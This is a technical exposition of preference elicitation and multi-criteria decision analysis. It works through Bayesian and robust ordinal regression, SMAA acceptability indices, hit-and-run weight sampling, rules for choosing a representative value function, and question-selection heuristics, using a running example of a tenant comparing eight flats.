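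The prior describes the gains in value on the separate pieces of the marginal value functions. It is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With all its parameters set to 1, the distribution is uniform, so every combination of gains is equally probable. The posterior has no simple formula, so a computer draws a large sample of value functions from it and calculates, for example, the share that rank a above b.

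The set of weight vectors can no longer be empty. Each vector implies that at least one of the three judgements about flats is a mistake, and the posterior assigns higher probability to the vectors under which the mistakes are least surprising.

In the formula as published, a single answer has very little effect because total values run only from 0 to 1. The largest possible lead is therefore 1, and even a flat with the best score on everything would beat one with the worst score on everything with a probability of only 73%. Under a uniform prior on the weights, A beats B with a probability of 44%. After the tenant says that A is better, this rises to 48%, so under the model, B is still slightly more likely to be the better flat.

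Multiplying the difference in value by a constant before applying the formula would make the answers count for more. With a constant of 20, the same statement raises the probability to 85%. As the constant grows without limit, the posterior for consistent judgements becomes uniform over the compatible set. For the three inconsistent judgements, the posterior concentrates at (15/38, 12/38, 11/38), the weights that minimise the total error. The constant represents how reliable the tenant's answers are, so the analyst should estimate it or justify the value chosen.

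The prior also matters when there are few answers. A uniform distribution over the gains is not uniform over the criterion weights. If the price curve has two pieces and the other two criteria have one each, the expected weight of price before any answers is one half, compared with one quarter for each of the others. Drawing the price curve in more detail has raised the expected weight of price from one third to one half.

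Some methods use more information than the choice between a and b. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* also models how long the person takes, assuming that people decide faster when the values are further apart. If the tenant took a long time to choose between L and M, the model would infer that their values are similar. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* treats the number of blank cards between two alternatives as a noisy measurement of the difference in value. In *Probabilistic ordinal regression methods for multiple criteria sorting*, Ru, Liu and colleagues (2023) let decision makers describe in words how confident they are in each example.

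In exchange, the analyst gives up necessary preference. Every function keeps some probability, so no conclusion is certain except those that follow from dominance. The method also treats contradictions as random error. This works for slips, which occur independently and tend to cancel out over many answers, but not for a missing criterion or a wrong formula, which can distort many answers in the same direction. A tenant who can't afford the more expensive flats would keep giving answers that no weighted sum can reproduce, and the model would keep treating them as noise. More answers would concentrate the probability on weights that don't describe the tenant's preferences.

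Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, accept the Bayesian argument against hard constraints, which is that a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights. But they object to the computing time and the prior that Bayesian methods require. They instead draw a large sample of weight vectors, count how many answers each one contradicts, and keep those whose count is the lowest or within k of the lowest. They assume that each answer is wrong with the same small probability, however close the two alternatives are. If that probability is 10%, a weight vector that disagrees with the true one on ten questions will contradict on average eight more answers than the true one, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. The method therefore discards wrong weights as answers accumulate, provided that true weights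 exist.

For the flats, every weight vector contradicts at least one of the tenant's judgements, and those that contradict only one form two separate regions. One is the original triangle, with 7% of all weight vectors, where A or E comes first. In the other, with 36%, B comes first. The weights between the two regions contradict both A over B and L over M. An average over both regions could easily fall in that gap and describe the tenant's preferences worse than weights from either region. It makes more sense to ask the tenant to compare A and B again.

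## Sampling the compatible set and choosing one function from it

Suppose the tenant compares A and B again, still prefers A, and withdraws the preference for L over M. The set of compatible weights returns to the original triangle, so E and F are again an open pair, each possibly preferred to the other. However, E scores higher than F under nearly all the compatible weights.

E leads F by 12.2 points at the first corner of the triangle and 22.0 at the second, but trails by 2.9 at the third. The lead changes at a constant rate along each side, so it reaches zero 9/47 of the way from the third corner to the first and 5/43 of the way from the third to the second. F wins only in the small triangle formed by these two points and the third corner. This triangle shares an angle with the whole one, so its share of the area is the product of the two fractions, 45/2021, or 2.2%, and E wins on the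 other 97.8%.

### Drawing weights at random

With more criteria, the compatible set has too many dimensions for this kind of geometry, so analysts draw a large random sample from it and count. The simplest method is to draw from all weight vectors and discard the incompatible ones. For the flats, this keeps about one draw in 14, but the proportion usually falls quickly as criteria are added. Analysts can also cut the set into simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles, and sample each exactly. *DBSOP* (2022) does this, but it nearly exhausted a computer's 32 GB of memory at ten dimensions.

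Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues (2013), in *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis*, showed that an older algorithm works for any set of weights that linear constraints define. Hit-and-run moves around inside the set as follows:

1. Find a starting point inside the set.
2. Choose a random direction in which the weights still add up to 1.
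3. Calculate how far one can go forwards and backwards before breaking a constraint. This gives a chord through the set.
4. Draw a point uniformly from the chord and move there.
5. Repeat from the new point, and keep only some of the points visited.

The software manual by van Valkenhoef and Tervonen, *"Hit and Run" and "Shake and Bake" for Sampling Uniformly from Convex Shapes*, describes two options for the starting point. One is the point with the most slack in its tightest constraint, which a linear program can find. The other is the average of the set's corners.

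For the flats, the algorithm could start at (0.58, 0.32, 0.10) and pick a random direction that shifts weight from commute to price. After a shift of t, the weights are (0.58 + t, 0.32 − t, 0.10). The preference for A over B requires t > −0.08, and the preference for C over D requires t < 0.08, so the chord runs from (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) to (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). If the uniform draw gives t = 0.05, the next point is (0.63, 0.27, 0.10), and the algorithm chooses a new direction from there.

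In the long run the points cover the set uniformly, but each point depends on the one before, so a short run may stay mostly in one part of the set. Tervonen and colleagues concluded from computational tests that with n weights one should keep only every (n − 1)³-th point, which is every eighth point for the flats and every 125th for six criteria. The same formula would mean keeping one point in 12,167 for the 24 gains in value in the Belgian road study.

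The recommended convergence check is autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each retained point correlates with earlier ones. If the check fails, the software can continue the same run. Analysts can also start several runs in different corners of the set and compare the results.

A tie needs special treatment because it makes the set flat. In the hiring case, the tie between Ferret and Frechet reduced the triangle to a line, so a step in almost any direction would leave it. *Notes on 'Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation'* (Van Valkenhoef, Tervonen and Postmus, 2014) extends the method to such cases by choosing directions only within the flat set.

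Dias and Vetschera, in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, describe 10,000 draws as the usual recommendation. If the draws are close to independent, the margin of error for any share estimated from them is then at most about one percentage point.

### Acceptability indices

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, or SMAA, began in 1998 as a method for decisions where nobody had stated any weights. It drew weights at random and reported how often each alternative came first. Later versions report two kinds of share:

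- The *pairwise winning index* p(a, b) is the share of the compatible set where a scores strictly higher than b.
- The *rank acceptability index* bʳ(a) is the share where a takes rank r.

For the flats, p(E, F) is 97.8%. These are the rank acceptability indices in per cent, which one can calculate exactly from areas in this small example:

| Flat | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
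| A | 84.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 1.2 | – | – | – | – |
| B | – | 17.0 | – | 20.2 | 43.7 | 19.1 | – | – |
| C | – | – | 1.2 | 63.6 | 35.0 | 0.2 | – | – |
| D | – | – | – | – | 19.1 | 52.4 | 28.5 | – |
| E | 15.7 | 67.3 | – | 13.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | – |
| F | – | – | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 27.0 | 70.7 | – |
| G | – | 6.3 | 93.4 | 0.3 | – | – | – | – |
| H | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 100 |

E's best rank is first and its worst is seventh, but it ranks seventh on less than 1% of the compatible set and in the top two on 83%. F can rank third but hardly ever does.

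An alternative's central weight vector describes the kind of tenant who would choose that flat. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) defines it as the average of all the weight vectors that rank the alternative first. It is about (0.59, 0.31, 0.11) for A and (0.57, 0.39, 0.03) for E. The price weights are almost the same, so the choice between A and E depends mainly on how the tenant weighs commute against space. The tenant may find this trade-off easier to think about than a percentage.

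Kadziński and Tervonen (2013), in *Robust multi-criteria ranking with additive value models and holistic pair-wise preference statements*, combined these shares with the exact results from mathematical programming. From the decision maker's pairwise comparisons, they derived the necessary and possible preferences, the share of functions that support each possible preference, the best and worst ranks, and the distribution of ranks between them. They demonstrated the approach by ranking 20 European countries by the quality of their universities, using four criteria.

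Kadziński (2016), in *Metodyka komputerowego wspomagania decyzji oparta na różnorodnych formach pośredniej informacji preferencyjnej*, an account of his own research, explains why both parts are needed. The shares add detail where the exact results leave many pairs open. But an estimated share of 0% or 100% doesn't prove that a result is impossible or necessary, and only the linear program can establish that a preference is necessary. For example, F beats G on 0.3% of the tenant's triangle. A sample of 500 independent draws would miss that region about one time in five, and the analyst would then report that G wins 100% of the time.

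Kadziński also says that the 2013 paper proves there are no gaps in the ranks an alternative can take, and that the proof relies on the convexity of the compatible set. The result doesn't carry over to weighted sums. The tenant's triangle is convex, but E can come second or fourth, never third. This is because G's score on every criterion lies exactly two thirds of the way from B's to E's, so G's weighted sum always lies between theirs, and B and G overtake E together when the price weight falls below 0.5.

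The theorem concerns general additive value functions, and with those E can come third. For example, suppose a price score of at least 70 is worth 0.45, a commute score of at least 55 is worth 0.32, and a space score of at least 40 is worth 0.23. This function agrees with both of the tenant's judgements and gives A 0.68, B 0.55, E 0.45 and every other flat less.

### What "uniform" assumes

The 97.8% is a share of an area. It would be the probability that the tenant prefers E to F only if all the compatible weight vectors were equally probable, and nothing the tenant has said implies that they are.

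It isn't clear what "equally probable" should mean. An analyst could use another procedure that also seems neutral, first drawing the price weight uniformly from its range of 0.39 to 0.80 and then drawing the commute weight uniformly from the values still allowed. This lowers E's share from 97.8% to 90.7%, because F wins at a narrow tip of the triangle and the procedure draws more points from the tips than their area warrants.

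The choice of distribution affects only the shares, which are the information sampling adds. It doesn't affect necessary preferences or the best and worst ranks, as long as every part of the set has some chance of being drawn.

The problem gets worse when the marginal value functions can change slope at breakpoints. The unknowns are then the gains in value between neighbouring breakpoints. If there are N gains and the analyst draws them uniformly, each has an expected value of 1/N by symmetry. A criterion with k of the gains therefore has an expected weight of k/N before the decision maker gives any judgements.

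This explains the rise in the price weight in the earlier Bayesian example. In UTA-GMS, where the breakpoints come from the alternatives' scores, the list of flats also affects the expected weights. The eight flats have five different scores for price, five for commute and four for space. With the two ends of each scale, that makes 6, 6 and 5 gains, so price has an expected weight of 6/17, or 35%. If the agency then lists a flat with a price score of 45, and with commute and space scores that other flats already have, price has 7 of the 18 gains and its expected weight rises to 39%.

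Adding the same number of breakpoints to each criterion doesn't solve this. With 100 gains on each of the three criteria, the expected weights are equal, but about 95% of the draws give price a weight between 0.28 and 0.39. The draws therefore imply near certainty that the criteria matter equally, although the procedure is meant to represent ignorance about the weights.

The analyst can avoid both effects by drawing the weights first and each curve separately. But the curves must still be drawn from some distribution, and Dias and Vetschera show how much the choice of distribution matters. They examine the sampler that Kadziński and Tervonen used for the universities. For each criterion, the sampler draws one random number for each score above the lowest, sorts the numbers, assigns them to those scores in order and rescales them so that the best score gets 1.

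The sampler uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. On the "System" criterion, the countries have 14 different scores between 37 and 82, and all but two are 59 or lower. A score of 59 is just under halfway along the scale, but it receives 11/13 (85%) of the full value on average because it is the third highest. Most of the sampled curves therefore rise steeply at first and then flatten out. If the scores were bunched near the top of the scale, most of the curves would rise slowly at first and then steeply.

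Dias and Vetschera propose first drawing the value of a score inside the scale, then the value of a score inside each of the two intervals this creates, and so on. In the version that best avoids bias in their tests, scores with wide gaps around them are more likely to come first. For each score, the sampler picks, with equal probability, the side above or below the straight line between the ends of the interval, then draws the value uniformly from that side.

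They reran the 20-country example with both samplers, taking 10,000 draws from each. To isolate the effect of the curves, they gave all four criteria a weight of 1/4 and used no preference statements.

| Share of draws in which the country comes first | Sorted random numbers | Repeated splitting |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 76% | 24% |
| Germany | 24% | 76% |

On two of the criteria, including "System", most countries have low scores, and the United Kingdom is among the best but behind Germany. When the curves flatten out near the top, Germany's lead on these criteria adds almost nothing to its overall value. The 76% probability that the United Kingdom comes first is therefore mostly a result of how the curves were randomly generated.

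The first sampler also makes the ranks look more certain than they are. It gives Portugal the same rank in 98% of draws, whereas with repeated splitting Portugal holds no rank in more than 64% of draws. Repeated splitting also found at least one more possible rank for 12 of the 20 countries.

Repeated splitting is clearly better than a sampler whose curves depend on how the scores are spaced, but it also makes an assumption, that curves are equally likely to bend in either direction. If the decision maker says that each further improvement is worth less than the last, the analyst should sample only curves that flatten out. Dias and Vetschera also give a method for this.

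Pelegrina and Pelissari also change the distribution, but for fairness. When the alternatives are people or social groups, they give more weight to simulated rankings that represent the groups more evenly. The resulting indices partly reflect a view about fairness, so they no longer measure shares of the compatible set.

### Inferring the distribution from tentative statements

Arcidiacono and colleagues answer the objection to uniform draws by inferring the distribution from what the decision maker says. They distinguish certain statements, such as "I definitely prefer a to b", from uncertain ones, such as "I tend to prefer a to b". The certain statements define the compatible set as before, and the uncertain ones affect how probable each function in it is:

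- Draw a large sample of functions that agree with the certain statements, and take their average as the reference function.
- Give each sampled function a probability that never increases with its distance from the reference function.
- For each uncertain preference for a over b, require the functions that rank a higher to have more total probability than those that rank b higher.

For a given sample, these conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can check whether they are consistent. Many distributions usually satisfy the conditions, so Arcidiacono and colleagues sample some with hit-and-run and average them. The rule about distance is new; a 2016 method used only the third condition and could give two almost identical functions very different probabilities.

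This uses information that the other methods leave unused. A tenant who leans towards one flat can say so without making a firm statement that permanently excludes some weights.

The rule about distance is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the tenant leans towards E over A. The average weights in the triangle are (0.58, 0.32, 0.10), which put A 2.3 points ahead of E. Any distribution whose density falls with distance from this average gives most of its probability to weights that favour A, so none can satisfy the tenant's statement. The linear program would report a contradiction, even though E comes first on 15.7% of the set and nothing the tenant has said rules it out. The 2016 method could represent this preference.

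A simpler version can instead be overconfident. It assumes that a function's probability falls with its distance from the average along a normal or exponential curve, and chooses the steepness that maximises the total probability of the functions that agree with all the uncertain statements. If the sampled function closest to the average is one of these, the method puts practically all the probability on it. A tenant who says only "I tend to prefer A to E" would then get indices of 0% or 100% for every pair. The more general version avoids this because it averages over many distributions.

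### Rules for choosing one function

Analysts sometimes want a single representative value function instead of a table of shares. The usual rules look for a function that is central in some sense, but they give quite different answers for the flats:

| Rule | Price | Commute | Space | Top flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin on the stated judgements | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | E |
| Average of a large uniform sample | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | A |
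| Average of the corners | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | A |
| Analytic centre | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | A |
| Largest minimum slope | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 | A and B tied |
| Largest minimum lead in the necessary preferences | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 | A |

The function with the largest margin is the solution found when testing whether the compatible set is empty. It gives the space criterion no weight and ranks E first, although E comes first in less than a sixth of the compatible set.

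The next three rules agree here only because the set is a triangle. If the tenant says that E is better than F, that answer cuts off the tip where F wins and leaves a set with four corners. Two of them lie close together at the cut, so that end of the set counts twice in the average of the corners, which moves to (0.56, 0.32, 0.12). E's lead over F at this average falls from 10.4 points to 8.6, although the tenant has confirmed that E is better. The average of a large sample moves the right way, to (0.59, 0.32, 0.09), and E's lead rises to 10.7.

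The analytic centre, which *ACUTA* (2010) uses, is the point where the product of the distances to all the constraints is largest. It stays away from every edge, including the one where space has no weight. But adding a constraint can move it, even if the constraint is redundant. Suppose the tenant also prefers a flat scoring (70, 10, 80) to one scoring (30, 60, 80). This adds nothing to the preference for A over B, so the compatible set doesn't change, but the analytic centre moves to (0.64, 0.29, 0.07).

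Maximising the minimum slope makes the flattest part of any marginal value function as steep as possible, so that no criterion drops out. For a weighted sum, this makes the smallest weight as large as possible. In the flats example, the rule selects the corner where A ties with B and C ties with D, so the analyst has to add a margin to keep the tenant's judgements. It also ranks F above E. The rule implicitly pushes the weights towards equality, but the tenant may not consider the criteria equally important.

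The last rule maximises the smallest lead among the 14 pairs with a necessary preference. The solution is (11/17, 5/17, 1/17), where every necessary preference holds by at least 3.5 points. Kadziński describes a related rule based on acceptability indices. The more compatible functions rank a above b, the larger a's lead should be under the representative function, while pairs without a clear winner should have similar scores. The representative function then summarises the results for the whole set, including which pairs remain open.

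For a weighted sum, the average of a large sample of compatible weights seems the easiest choice to defend. A flat's total under the average weights equals the average of its totals under all the sampled weights, so every sampled function contributes to the result. But the average depends on the distribution the analyst samples from, which raises the difficulties described above. Researchers have compared rules for choosing one function on artificial decision makers and on car buyers, and those tests are better evidence of accuracy than geometric arguments.

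An analyst can produce a single ranking without choosing a single function. Pelegrina and Pelissari describe two ways to do this directly from the rank acceptability indices. The first orders the alternatives by expected rank, which is 1.2 for A, 2.3 for E and 2.9 for G. The second assigns each alternative a different rank to maximize the sum of the corresponding indices. For the flats, both give the order A, E, G, C, B, D, F, H, which is also the order under the average weights.

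### When one function is needed

Kadziński gives two reasons for choosing a single function. Some decisions call for exact parameter values, and most users find one function less abstract than a set. An organisation needs exact values, for example, when it has to publish its scoring formula in advance, or when it must score applications as they arrive and can't consult the decision maker each time.

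The second is weaker, since a single function is easy to understand partly because it leaves out the uncertainty. The analyst can reduce this problem by showing the acceptability indices alongside the function. For instance, C is 0.7 points ahead of B under the average weights, and the tenant might think this settles the matter, but the pairwise winning index shows that C beats B on only 63% of the compatible set.

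The tenant doesn't need a single function to choose among these eight flats, since comparing A with E is enough. But if the tenant asked a letting agent to go through fifty new advertisements a day and forward the best five, the agent would need one set of weights, and the average would be a reasonable start. If the fifth and sixth flats on a given day were as close as B and C, the agent would do better to forward both.

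## Simulation studies of which questions to ask and how accurate the results are

An analyst who gives the average weights to a letting agent can't check how close they are to the tenant's own weights, because nobody knows what those are. Simulations get round this by inventing the tenant. The usual design has four steps:

1. Draw a hidden value function at random, for example a weighted sum with the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).
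2. Let this function answer the questions. It gives A 59 points and B 50, and C 51 and D 48, so the artificial tenant prefers A to B and C to D.
3. Pass the answers, but not the weights, to the method under test.
4. Compare the method's ranking or best choice with the one under the hidden weights.

A method that averages the compatible weights ranks the flats A, E, G, C, B, D, F, H, which is correct for this tenant. An artificial tenant with the weights (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) would give the same two answers and so get the same ranking, but E should then be sixth instead of second. Researchers repeat this with hundreds or thousands of hidden functions and report how often the method finds the best alternative (the hit rate), how many questions it needs, or Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

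The artificial tenant fits the assumed model by construction. The tenant who couldn't afford the more expensive flats gave three answers that no weighted sum can reproduce, and a simulation that draws hidden weighted sums would never produce such a person. Artificial tenants also don't get tired or misread advertisements, and any mistakes they make follow a formula the researcher chose. So a simulation shows how well a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real people. It is still a useful filter, since a method that does badly with ideal answers is unlikely to do better with real ones. It also allows a fair comparison between methods. Wójcik (2024) complains in *Experimental analysis of the properties of models and decision support methods* that papers proposing a new procedure usually present an application but don't compare the procedure with its competitors.

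### Halving the compatible set

If answers are error-free, a question is informative when either answer would remove a large part of the compatible set. By this standard, E against F is a poor question to ask the tenant, who will most likely choose E, because that answer would remove only 2.2% of the set.

The analyst can invent a better pair. If flat J scores 69 for price, 20 for commute and 57 for space, and flat K scores 40, 81 and 30, J's lead over K is 29w₁ − 61w₂ + 27w₃. This equals −11 at the corner (5/9, 4/9, 0), 11 at (4/5, 1/5, 0) and 0 at (15/38, 12/38, 11/38). The line on which J and K tie therefore runs from that corner to the midpoint of the opposite side and divides the triangle into two equal areas. Ten questions that each halved the set of compatible weights would leave less than 0.1% of it.

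Van Valkenhoef and Tervonen (2016), in *Entropy-optimal weight constraint elicitation with additive multi-attribute utility models*, compare questions by their expected information gain. If all compatible weights are equally probable and the answers contain no errors, the question about J and K yields one bit, the most a question with two answers can yield. The question about E and F yields 0.15 bits.

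In marketing, Toubia and colleagues developed a halving rule called the polyhedral method in 2003 and 2004. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) explain in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* that the method finds the analytic centre of the compatible set and encloses the set in an ellipsoid. It then constructs two products whose tie line passes through the centre, roughly at right angles to the ellipsoid's longest axis. The angle matters because a cut can halve the set's area without making it any shorter. For example, if the tenant prefers J to K, the corners (4/5, 1/5, 0) and (15/38, 12/38, 11/38) both remain at the edge of the set, so the price weight can still be anything between 0.39 and 0.80.

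Wei and colleagues point out that nobody had proved that the polyhedral method shrinks the set to a single point, partly because successive cuts can be almost parallel. In each round, their own method finds the smallest ball that contains the compatible set, chooses as many mutually perpendicular cuts through the ball's centre as there are free weights, and then constructs the pairs of products that produce these cuts. They prove that each round reduces the diameter of the set by at least a fixed proportion.

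For the tenant, who has two free weights, a round takes two questions and leaves at most a quarter of a circle, which fits in a circle with 71% of the original radius. With six criteria, a round takes five questions, and by the same reasoning the radius is only guaranteed to shrink to 89% of its original length. In the worst case, halving the radius could then take seven rounds, or 35 questions. In the numerical experiments with weighted sums, the new method converged about as fast as the polyhedral method. In an application to pricing wireless headsets, it generally reduced the remaining uncertainty more steadily.

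*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also weighs speed against guarantees. It compares a cutting-plane method, which works well in practice but has no advance guarantee, with a sieving algorithm that provably converges to the user's weights. A hybrid of the two outperformed both of them and earlier methods.

Most of these guarantees assume that the person always answers correctly, and halving questions make that assumption hard to satisfy. When a pair splits the set evenly, its members are close in value under many of the weights the person might have. J and K tie exactly at the average weights and are within 5 points of each other on 70% of the triangle, compared with 17% for E and F. The most informative question is therefore also the one the tenant is most likely to get wrong. *Efficient pairwise preference elicitation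 allowing for indifference* (2017) deals with this by letting the person declare two alternatives equally good if their values differ by no more than a personal threshold. It then compares several rules for choosing pairs under this condition.

### Questions for a ranking and questions for a choice

A smaller set of compatible weights is useful to the tenant only if it helps to choose a flat, or perhaps to rank the flats. The order of fourteen pairs of flats is still undecided, and two flats, A and E, can still come first. The table shows how six possible questions would change this. Where a cell has two numbers, the first applies if the tenant prefers the flat named first, and the second if the tenant prefers the other. The average assumes that all compatible weights are equally probable.

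| Question | Split of the set (%) | Pairs still open | Average | Flats that can still come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J or K | 50 / 50 | 11 / 13 | 12.0 | 1 / 2 |
| E or F | 98 / 2 | 11 / 4 | 10.8 | 2 / 1 |
| B or D | 81 / 19 | 13 / 0 | 10.5 | 2 / 1 |
| A or E | 84 / 16 | 11 / 4 | 9.9 | 1 / 1 |
| B or C | 37 / 63 | 11 / 5 | 7.2 | 2 / 2 |
| B or E | 17 / 83 | 6 / 6 | 6.0 | 1 / 2 |

The question that halves the set is the worst of the six for producing a ranking, even worse than the one about E and F. Nine of the fourteen open pairs are open only because their order changes near the corner (15/38, 12/38, 11/38), and both halves include part of that corner. The question about B and E separates the corner from the rest of the set, so either answer settles eight pairs. For choosing a flat, the best question is the obvious one, whether the tenant prefers A or E. Among the pairs of real flats,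 B and C split the set most evenly, but neither answer would help the tenant choose.

In *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models*, Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017) looked for rules that reach a ranking in few questions. Trying every sequence to find the best one is impractical, because even fourteen pairs can come in 87 billion orders. Their rules instead score every possible question about the pairs still open at each stage. Each rule measures the remaining uncertainty by the necessary preferences, the best and worst ranks, the pairwise winning indices or the rank acceptability indices. In his doctoral thesis, *Nowe metody dezagregacji preferencji i analizy post factum z wykorzystaniem modelu wiedzy*, Ciomek (2019) explains that the rule first works out how much each possible answer would reduce the uncertainty, then combines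 these figures into one score for the question.

In tests on artificial and real data, one of the most effective rules for ranking was to ask the question that leaves the fewest open pairs on average, which for the flats means B or E. A similar rule did well for choice. It counts the alternatives that can still come first, not the open pairs, so it would pick A or E. For sorting, the best rule was to ask about the alternative whose category is most uncertain, as measured by entropy. An experiment with 101 people supported the results for ranking.

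Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017) studied choice problems in more detail in *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems*. They followed every possible sequence of answers to its end for simpler problems, and simulated many decision makers for larger ones. Choosing questions carefully helped most when there were many alternatives, few criteria and few breakpoints in the value functions. This makes sense because each answer settles many other pairs when there are few unknowns, and there are more bad questions to avoid when there are many alternatives.

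They also measured uncertainty by the entropy of the first-rank acceptability indices. For the flats, the indices of 84.3% for A and 15.7% for E give an entropy of 0.63 bits. An answer can raise the entropy even when it rules out half the possible weights. If the tenant prefers K to J, for example, E's share doubles to 31.4% and the entropy rises to 0.90 bits. A rule for choosing questions therefore has to average over the possible answers, and its result depends on the probability it assigns to each. If it treated both answers to every question as equally probable, asking "E or F?" would leave 7.5 pairs open on average, fewer than the 8 left by asking "B or C?".

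An analyst can also score a question by its worst outcome. In the question about B and D, an answer of D would settle the whole ranking of the eight flats, but the more likely answer, B, would settle no other pair. Ciomek recommends scoring by the worst outcome in a single analysis and by the average when many decision makers will answer the questions, because less informative answers from some people are then balanced by more informative answers from others.

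All these rules look only one answer ahead, so they can't account for a question that achieves little by itself but makes the next one very informative. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs, to simulate sequences of questions and answers.

Minimax regret instead measures how much the tenant could lose by deciding now. The regret of a flat under given weights is the number of points by which it trails the best flat. A's largest regret over the compatible set is 3.3 points, where E beats it at the corner (5/9, 4/9, 0). E's largest regret is 6.3 points and G's is 10, so A is the safest choice. The analyst would naturally ask next whether the tenant prefers A to E, since A's largest regret is against E. The analyst can also use the largest regret to decide when to stop, because a tenant who doesn't mind losing up to 5 points can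 take A without answering more questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, trace this way of choosing questions, which aims to reduce minimax regret, to work by Boutilier and colleagues in 2006.

### Questions when answers contain errors

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's own method, ALEC, is designed to find the best alternative when answers are unreliable. The decision maker says how many times better one alternative is than another, as in the analytic hierarchy process. After each answer, the method estimates a score for every alternative and ranks them. The decision maker then compares the top-ranked alternative with the highest-ranked one it has not yet been compared with. Once the top-ranked alternative has been compared with all the others, the method moves on to the second-ranked alternative.

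In the simulations, each artificial person had hidden scores for 7, 11 or 15 alternatives, with the best possible score nine times the worst possible one. The answers were the true ratios multiplied by random errors. A typical error changed a ratio by a factor of 1.16 in the easiest setting, 1.35 in the middle one and 1.65 in the hardest. Every rule started from the same few comparisons, and each setting had 1,000 artificial people. These are the hit rates, in per cent, for 15 alternatives after 30 of the 105 possible comparisons:

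| How the rule chooses questions | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.2 | 61.4 | 43.8 |
| To estimate all the scores accurately | 77.5 | 60.6 | 47.9 |
| Leader first, with the ranking fixed at the start | 79.9 | 66.5 | 49.9 |
| Leader first, with a new ranking after each answer (ALEC) | 82.1 | 68.2 | 56.0 |
| By the sensitivity of the estimates (Harker-log) | 82.4 | 70.7 | 53.4 |
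| All 105 comparisons | 85.5 | 76.1 | 67.5 |

As with the flats, a rule designed to learn everything roughly equally well is a poor way to find the best alternative. With medium errors, it did no better than asking random questions. Updating the ranking after each answer helped with 15 alternatives but made almost no difference with seven. ALEC didn't clearly beat the best version of an older rule that Harker proposed in 1987, which asks for the comparison that would change the estimates most.

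Results can exceed those in the bottom row, because a complete set of answers contains errors too. With small errors, ALEC reached 85.9% after 45 comparisons, slightly more than the 85.5% for all 105. With large errors, even all 105 comparisons would identify the best alternative only about two times in three. ALEC reached 65.2% after 45, so the remaining 60 would have added little. The method mostly confuses alternatives that are nearly equal, so a wrong choice is often almost as good as the best one.

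Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore recommend stopping once a cautious estimate of the probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best alternative falls to 10% or less, or after a fixed maximum number of questions. With 11 or 15 alternatives, this rule saved 11% to 36% of the additional questions allowed. Among the runs that stopped early, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of cases, which is within the target. But this result depends on a sensible assumption about the size of the errors. When the method assumed errors half as large, the figure for the hardest setting rose to more than 17%. An analyst can't look up how error-prone a real person is, so the guarantee is less secure in practice than in the simulation.

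ALEC also doesn't use scores on criteria. It can't infer from a comparison of A with E how price trades off against commute, so, unlike robust ordinal regression, it can't apply the answer to flats the tenant hasn't compared. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the order in which to ask questions than about how many questions a method based on criteria would need.

Grillo, Kotłowski and Kadziński (2025), in *Ordinal regression meets online learning*, treat the answers as a sequence to predict. Before each answer, the algorithm assigns a probability to each possible answer. The lower the probability it gave the actual answer, the larger its penalty. If it gave the tenant's answer a probability of 0.8, for example, the usual logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Regret here is the algorithm's total penalty minus that of the single value function that does best once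 all the answers are known, which differs from its meaning in minimax regret.

Grillo and colleagues prove limits on this regret for Bayesian methods and for a regularised form of maximum likelihood, which picks the function that best explains the answers so far, with a penalty for extreme functions. They consider two models of how values determine answers. One is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the other, the probability of an answer is a linear function of the difference in value, such as (1 + U(a) − U(b))/2, so the probability of a series of answers is a product of linear functions of the weights. The wealth of an investor who keeps fixed shares of his money in several stocks has the same form, so results about investment carry over.

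Bounds in online learning normally hold for any sequence of answers, including those of someone whose preferences are not additive, so they complement simulations, which have to assume a particular kind of person. But the bounds are relative to the best additive value function. If no such function predicts the tenant's answers well, an algorithm that does almost as well as the best one will also predict badly. Grillo and colleagues' methods also outperformed the best existing approaches in tests on synthetic and real data.

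### Testing rules for choosing one function

For the flats, one can run the standard test of representative functions exactly, using areas instead of random draws. Suppose the hidden weights are equally likely to lie anywhere in the tenant's triangle. Three of the rules for choosing a single function then perform as follows, with a tiny margin added to the last so that it respects the tenant's two judgements:

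| Rule | Finds the best flat | Open pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a large uniform sample | 84% | 88% |
| Largest margin on the stated judgements | 16% | 83% |
| Largest minimum slope | 84% | 35% |

The function with the largest margin ranks the flats almost as well as the average does, but its one additional mistake is at the top of the ranking, where the tenant will notice it. The function with the largest minimum slope finds the best flat as often as the average does, but orders the other flats worse than chance. A study that reported only ranking accuracy, or only how often each rule finds the best flat, would mislead readers about both rules.

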